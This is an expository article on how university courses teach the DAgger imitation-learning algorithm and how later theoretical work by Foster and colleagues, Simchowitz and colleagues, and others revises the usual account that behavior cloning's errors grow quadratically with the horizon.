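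## How courses teach the paper and researchers explain its influence

DAgger has a regular place in courses on robot learning and reinforcement learning, usually in the lecture on why behavior cloning fails.

### How the courses present it

CS285, Sergey Levine's course on deep reinforcement learning at Berkeley, covers DAgger in its second lecture. According to JackYFL's *CS285 DRL Notes* (2026), Levine first presents behavior cloning as ordinary supervised learning, with ALVINN as the historical example. He then explains compounding errors and arrives at the T²ε bound, which he warns is pessimistic because real systems sometimes recover. Demonstrations that include some mistakes and recoveries can even produce a more robust policy than flawless demonstrations.

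Another set of notes on the lecture, *CS285*, lists DAgger last among the remedies, after better data collection, stronger models and training on several tasks at once. The lecture ends with general weaknesses of imitation learning. People can supply only limited data, while deep learning works best with plenty, and they are bad at giving some kinds of action, such as low-level motor commands. People can also learn by themselves, a point that leads naturally to reinforcement learning. In one version of the first homework, students complete a behavior cloning program for simulated robots. A setting in the program switches on DAgger, which uses an already trained policy as the expert.

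Levine's *Learning-Based Control & Imitation* (2021), the slides for a more general Berkeley course on neural networks, introduces the problem with a text example. A language model happens to write "I drive", which it never saw in training, and continues with nonsense such as "hippo". A cloned driving policy that drifts off the road has the same problem. Levine says DAgger deals with it, but that collecting and labeling the data is costly. He advises readers to "try behavioral cloning first, but prepare to be disappointed".

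Cornell's CS4789 teaches more of the theory behind the algorithm. Its 2025 lecture *Interactive Imitation Learning* uses an example with three states. The expert moves immediately from the starting state to one that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and stays there. A wrong first action leads to a third state that the expert never visits and that gives no reward. The cloned policy has no training data from that third state and, once there, never leaves.

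Each later reward counts for a little less, by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, the expert's total is 99. Suppose the cloned policy gets the first action wrong 10% of the time. Its error rate on the expert's states is only 0.001, because the starting state makes up 1% of them, but it loses 10% of the reward, or 9.9. In general the loss is

εγ / (1 − γ)².

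Since 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the horizon, the loss is quadratic in it.

The Cornell lecture then works through DAgger round by round, using slides credited to Bagnell, Ross and Arun Venkatraman that include the kart game and the forest drone. It ends with a version of the online-learning argument that adds a penalty to Follow-the-Leader to keep the policy from changing too sharply.

Other courses have students build the algorithm or present the paper. In Stanford's *CS224R Spring 2026 Homework 1* (2026), students train a policy to play Flappy Bird by behavior cloning and then improve it with DAgger, using a deterministic expert. The University of Washington's *Homework 1* (2026) requires both algorithms with two kinds of policy, one of which can represent several good actions in the same state. Oh's *Robot Learning*, a 2026 course at Seoul National University, presents the 2011 paper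 by its full title, with the kart experiment. At the University of Texas, students in CS391R presented the paper in 2021, 2022 and 2023.

The lecturers do not explain why they chose this paper, so the reasons here are inferences from their materials. Students who know supervised learning already know most of the algorithm, and they can see the failure it addresses in a drawing of a car leaving the road. A more theoretical course can use the proof as an application of online learning. Because the algorithm needs an expert to keep answering queries, it also leads into the next topic, reinforcement learning, which needs no expert.

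A lecturer at the University of Utah asks the class why DAgger might be hard to implement, and later why it might be easy. It can be easy when a program, called an "algorithmic supervisor", acts as the expert. The homework at Berkeley and Stanford is practical because its experts are programs too. Students don't have to label thousands of states by hand, though doing so would give them a much better idea of the algorithm's main drawback, which is how much labeling it needs from the expert.

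These courses are not independent endorsements of the paper. The Utah lecturer adapted some slides from CS285, and the Cornell slides come partly from two of the paper's authors. Having good slides available gives other lecturers a reason to keep the topic even if it is no longer the best choice.

### How researchers account for its influence

Researchers rarely say outright why this paper, and not one of its neighbors, became the standard reference. Their introductions to it support four explanations.

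Many papers cite the 2011 DAgger paper as the reference for the problem of compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) cites it for the problem and again for DAgger as "a standard method" for reducing these errors. A clear statement of the problem is useful to anyone writing an introduction, but it doesn't explain why the 2011 paper overtook the 2010 one, since Ross and Bagnell had already described the problem and proved the quadratic bound in the earlier paper.

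The algorithm's simplicity better explains that difference. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents DAgger as an extension of behavior cloning designed for this one problem. JackYFL concludes from the Berkeley lecture that DAgger matters because it fixes the data, "not because it changes network architecture". Someone with a working cloning program can implement DAgger by putting a loop around it. The 2010 methods needed either a separate policy for every time step or a random mixture of policies.

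Theorists value the way DAgger reduces imitation to a problem that others have already studied. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, place their proof in this "classical tradition" of reducing imitation to supervised learning. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, keep the structure of DAgger but use a different online learner. For engineers, the reduction is probably more a convenience than a reason to value the paper, since it lets them use whatever supervised learner they have.

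The 2011 paper also connects fields that had separate literatures. Bagnell wrote his 2015 survey both for machine-learning experts who might take up imitation and for people who could use its tools. Because the survey covers the whole subject, it shows his aims more than the 2011 paper's influence. Later papers that connect the same fields are better evidence. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, including Bagnell, 2025) traces the teacher-student training of robots to "imitation learning and structured prediction" and cites SEARN beside DAgger. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats DAgger and on-policy distillation of language models as two cases of one method.

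Lectures and papers sometimes credit the wrong paper. A 2019 lecture at the University of Washington attributes the quadratic bound to the 2011 paper, although it comes from the 2010 one. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) makes the opposite mistake and calls the 2010 paper seminal for proposing DAgger. A University of Toronto lecture correctly lists compounding errors under 2010 and the algorithm under 2011. Because the mistakes go in both directions, it is hard to tell which paper gains from them.

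### Does interaction turn quadratic error into linear error?

Courses usually teach that errors grow with the square of the horizon under behavior cloning but only in proportion to it under DAgger. According to a 2026 lecture at the University of Washington, cloning needs "a quadratic amount of data" and may do badly even then. But Foster and colleagues proved that cloning needs much less data than that for a large class of problems.

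They compare methods by the number of expert demonstrations each one needs, whereas the older bounds take the policy's error rate ε as given. Their main result assumes that the expert is deterministic and that the learner chooses from a set of policies that includes the expert's own, a condition theorists call realizability. The learner minimizes the logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models. This loss is the sum of log(1/p) over all recorded actions, where p is the probability that the policy gives to the action the expert took.

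Let n be the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of candidate policies and R the largest total reward possible in one run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The horizon T affects the number of demonstrations needed only through R. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, R is 1 and a longer task needs no more demonstrations. If every step can earn 1, R equals T and the number needed grows linearly with T. The older analysis of cloning had an extra factor of T.

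The factor of T came from combining two steps, each of which is tight by itself. The older analysis used the demonstrations to bound the error rate per step, then multiplied by T to allow for mistakes that spoil the rest of the run. The new proof uses the demonstrations to bound the chance of a disagreement over a whole run directly. This works because, until the learner first disagrees with the expert, it is in states that the expert would also have reached, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is in control.

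In the Cornell example, every demonstration contains the right first action, to which the cloned policy gives a probability of only 0.9. After 50 demonstrations, it gives the recorded first actions a combined probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200, while the expert's policy gives them a probability of 1. The logarithmic loss therefore strongly favors the expert's policy, however long the rest of the task is. Judged only by its per-step error rate of 0.001, the cloned policy would seem to take about a thousand demonstrations to rule out.

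Minimizing the number of mistakes gives a similar guarantee when every candidate policy is deterministic and training finds a perfect fit, but the guarantee fails if the fit is slightly off. The logarithmic loss is much less sensitive to small optimization errors.

DAgger's bound in this setting is proportional to uT · log|Π| / n, where u is again the most reward that one mistake can lose if the expert takes over afterward. With a reward at every step and u = 1, the bound grows linearly in T, as it does for cloning. Foster and colleagues also constructed a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which no method can do better than linear growth, even if it can query the expert throughout and the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss of reward.

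How fast the shortfall grows as tasks get longer depends heavily on whether one policy handles every time step or each step has its own policy. The table gives this growth for a fixed number of demonstrations and a deterministic expert.

| Method and reward | One policy shared across steps | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, total reward at most 1 | None | Linear |
| Cloning, up to 1 per step | Linear | Quadratic |
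| DAgger, up to 1 per step, mistakes cheap to repair | Linear | Linear |

The familiar contrast between quadratic and linear growth holds in the right-hand column. Almost all practical systems belong in the middle column because they use the same neural network at every step.

If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with T², where T is the number of steps, even when rewards are bounded by 1 per step and the policy is shared across steps. Interaction with the expert can't improve on this in the worst case. The number needed grows linearly with T again if no single action changes the expected outcome by much.

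Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. The cloned policy's shortfall hardly changed with the horizon, and in the game it shrank slightly. But it grew when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets correctly. Longer sequences need a more complex policy, which is harder to learn from the same number of examples. In these tests the learner had the same network design as its expert, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly, which many robots can't do.

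### Where interaction still helps

Foster and colleagues found that interaction can still help. In one of their constructions, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but any bad first action is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger needs far fewer episodes than cloning because it can learn the correction instead of the pattern. The task has only two steps, so this advantage doesn't come from a long horizon. They found other advantages when the expert also reports how bad each action would be, as in AggreVaTe, and when a learner deliberately visits a state that reveals which expert it is copying. Plain DAgger doesn't get this last benefit because it doesn't explore on purpose. They admit that these examples are somewhat contrived.

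The cost of labels makes a more practical difference. Foster and colleagues count whole runs, so a DAgger run in which the expert labels 1,000 states counts the same as one recorded demonstration. Li and Zhang count labeled states instead. Their variant of DAgger, STAGGER, runs the current policy, asks the expert to label one randomly chosen state, and updates at once. With N labels, its shortfall is at most about uT · log|Π| / N. For cloning on recordings with the same total cost, the bound is about RT · log|Π| / (CN), where C is the cost of an interactive label relative to a recorded one.

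STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee if C is well below R/u. If a run can earn a reward of 1,000 and a mistake loses at most 5, an interactive label could cost dozens of times as much as a label for cloning and still be worth it. On several of four simulated robot tasks, each 1,000 steps long, STAGGER needed half as many labels as cloning to do at least as well. The benefit was smaller on the easier tasks. The experts were trained networks, so the experiments provide little evidence about the price C for a tired human.

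Realizability fails when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. If the learner's best policy disagrees with the expert at rate ε on the expert's states, cloning can again earn about RTε less than the expert, which is the 2010 bound when each step can earn 1. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that an efficient offline method is unlikely to do much better in the worst case. It leaves open how far access to the expert could help.

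DAgger does not always work when a simulated teacher sees more than its student, which is a common setup. Song and colleagues trained such teachers to make simulated bodies walk or run, then trained students that saw only recent observations to imitate them. This imitation, called distillation, competed well with reinforcement learning when the motion was predictable, but less well as they added random noise to the motors. If two situations look identical to the student but the teacher acts differently in each, the student cannot learn from more labels which one it is in. Training the teacher with extra motor noise sometimes made it easier to imitate.

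*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), which Bagnell co-wrote, had already called for benchmarks in a "Goldilocks" regime of moderately hard problems, where cloning fails but imitation is still feasible. A test that cloning solves easily can't reveal much about the value of interaction.

### Continuous actions and noisy experts

Simchowitz and colleagues are more pessimistic about simple cloning for robots than the textbook is. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues requires the learner to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. A learner can do this when the action is one of four buttons, but one predicting a steering angle may come extremely close to the expert's angle without ever matching it exactly.

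Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small differences of this kind can grow exponentially with the horizon, T. They constructed systems in which any disturbance dies away quickly, whether the system is left alone or controlled by the expert. Even so, for any smooth, deterministic learner that sees only recordings, there is a case in which its error in use is at least about 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and over 17,000 at 200.

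The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. The control that stabilizes one system makes the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. No method that learns a policy of the simple kind from the same recordings can avoid this problem.

More complex policies can avoid the exponential growth of errors in that construction, which may help explain why two techniques are popular in robotics. Diffusion policies generate actions by gradually refining random noise, and action chunking commits the robot to several actions before it observes its surroundings again. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help. But if the system is unstable, exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for every method that learns from recordings alone. Simchowitz and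 colleagues did not analyze DAgger, so their theorem gives a reason to try interaction but doesn't prove that interaction is enough. The theorem also doesn't describe every robot task, since the simulated walker in the 2024 experiments had continuous actions too and its errors did not grow noticeably.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies the two remedies in its title because of this result. Chunking is often said to help because making fewer decisions shortens the effective horizon. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) casts doubt on this explanation with a theoretical example in which errors can double at every step. In that example, a policy that decides at every step but uses older observations reduces the compounding of errors exactly as much as chunking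 does.

On-policy distillation tends to outperform cloning in language models, even though cloning ought to do well there. The actions are discrete, and a teacher and student with the same architecture satisfy realizability. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the teacher is noisy. In their model, the teacher usually takes the ideal expert's action but takes a corrupted one with probability η, and the student tries to match the ideal expert.

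The number of recorded runs that cloning needs then grows roughly as (1 − η)^(−T). A teacher that errs on 5% of steps completes a 100-step run without a mistake about once in 170 attempts. With interaction, the student's own actions determine the next state, so the teacher's bad suggestions do not throw the run off course. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the requirement then grows only polynomially with the horizon. Their proof makes the unrealistic assumption that the student knows the kind and amount of noise, but they extend the analysis to unknown noise when the ideal expert is deterministic. Their version of distillation clearly beat cloning under heavy noise in adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and in school mathematics problems.

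Most of the classroom account of DAgger is still correct in light of this work. Cloned policies do drift into unfamiliar states, and the T²ε bound holds. The claim about "a quadratic amount of data" needs qualification, because it is too pessimistic when the expert is deterministic, has discrete actions and can be represented by one shared network, and far too optimistic for some continuous or noisy tasks.
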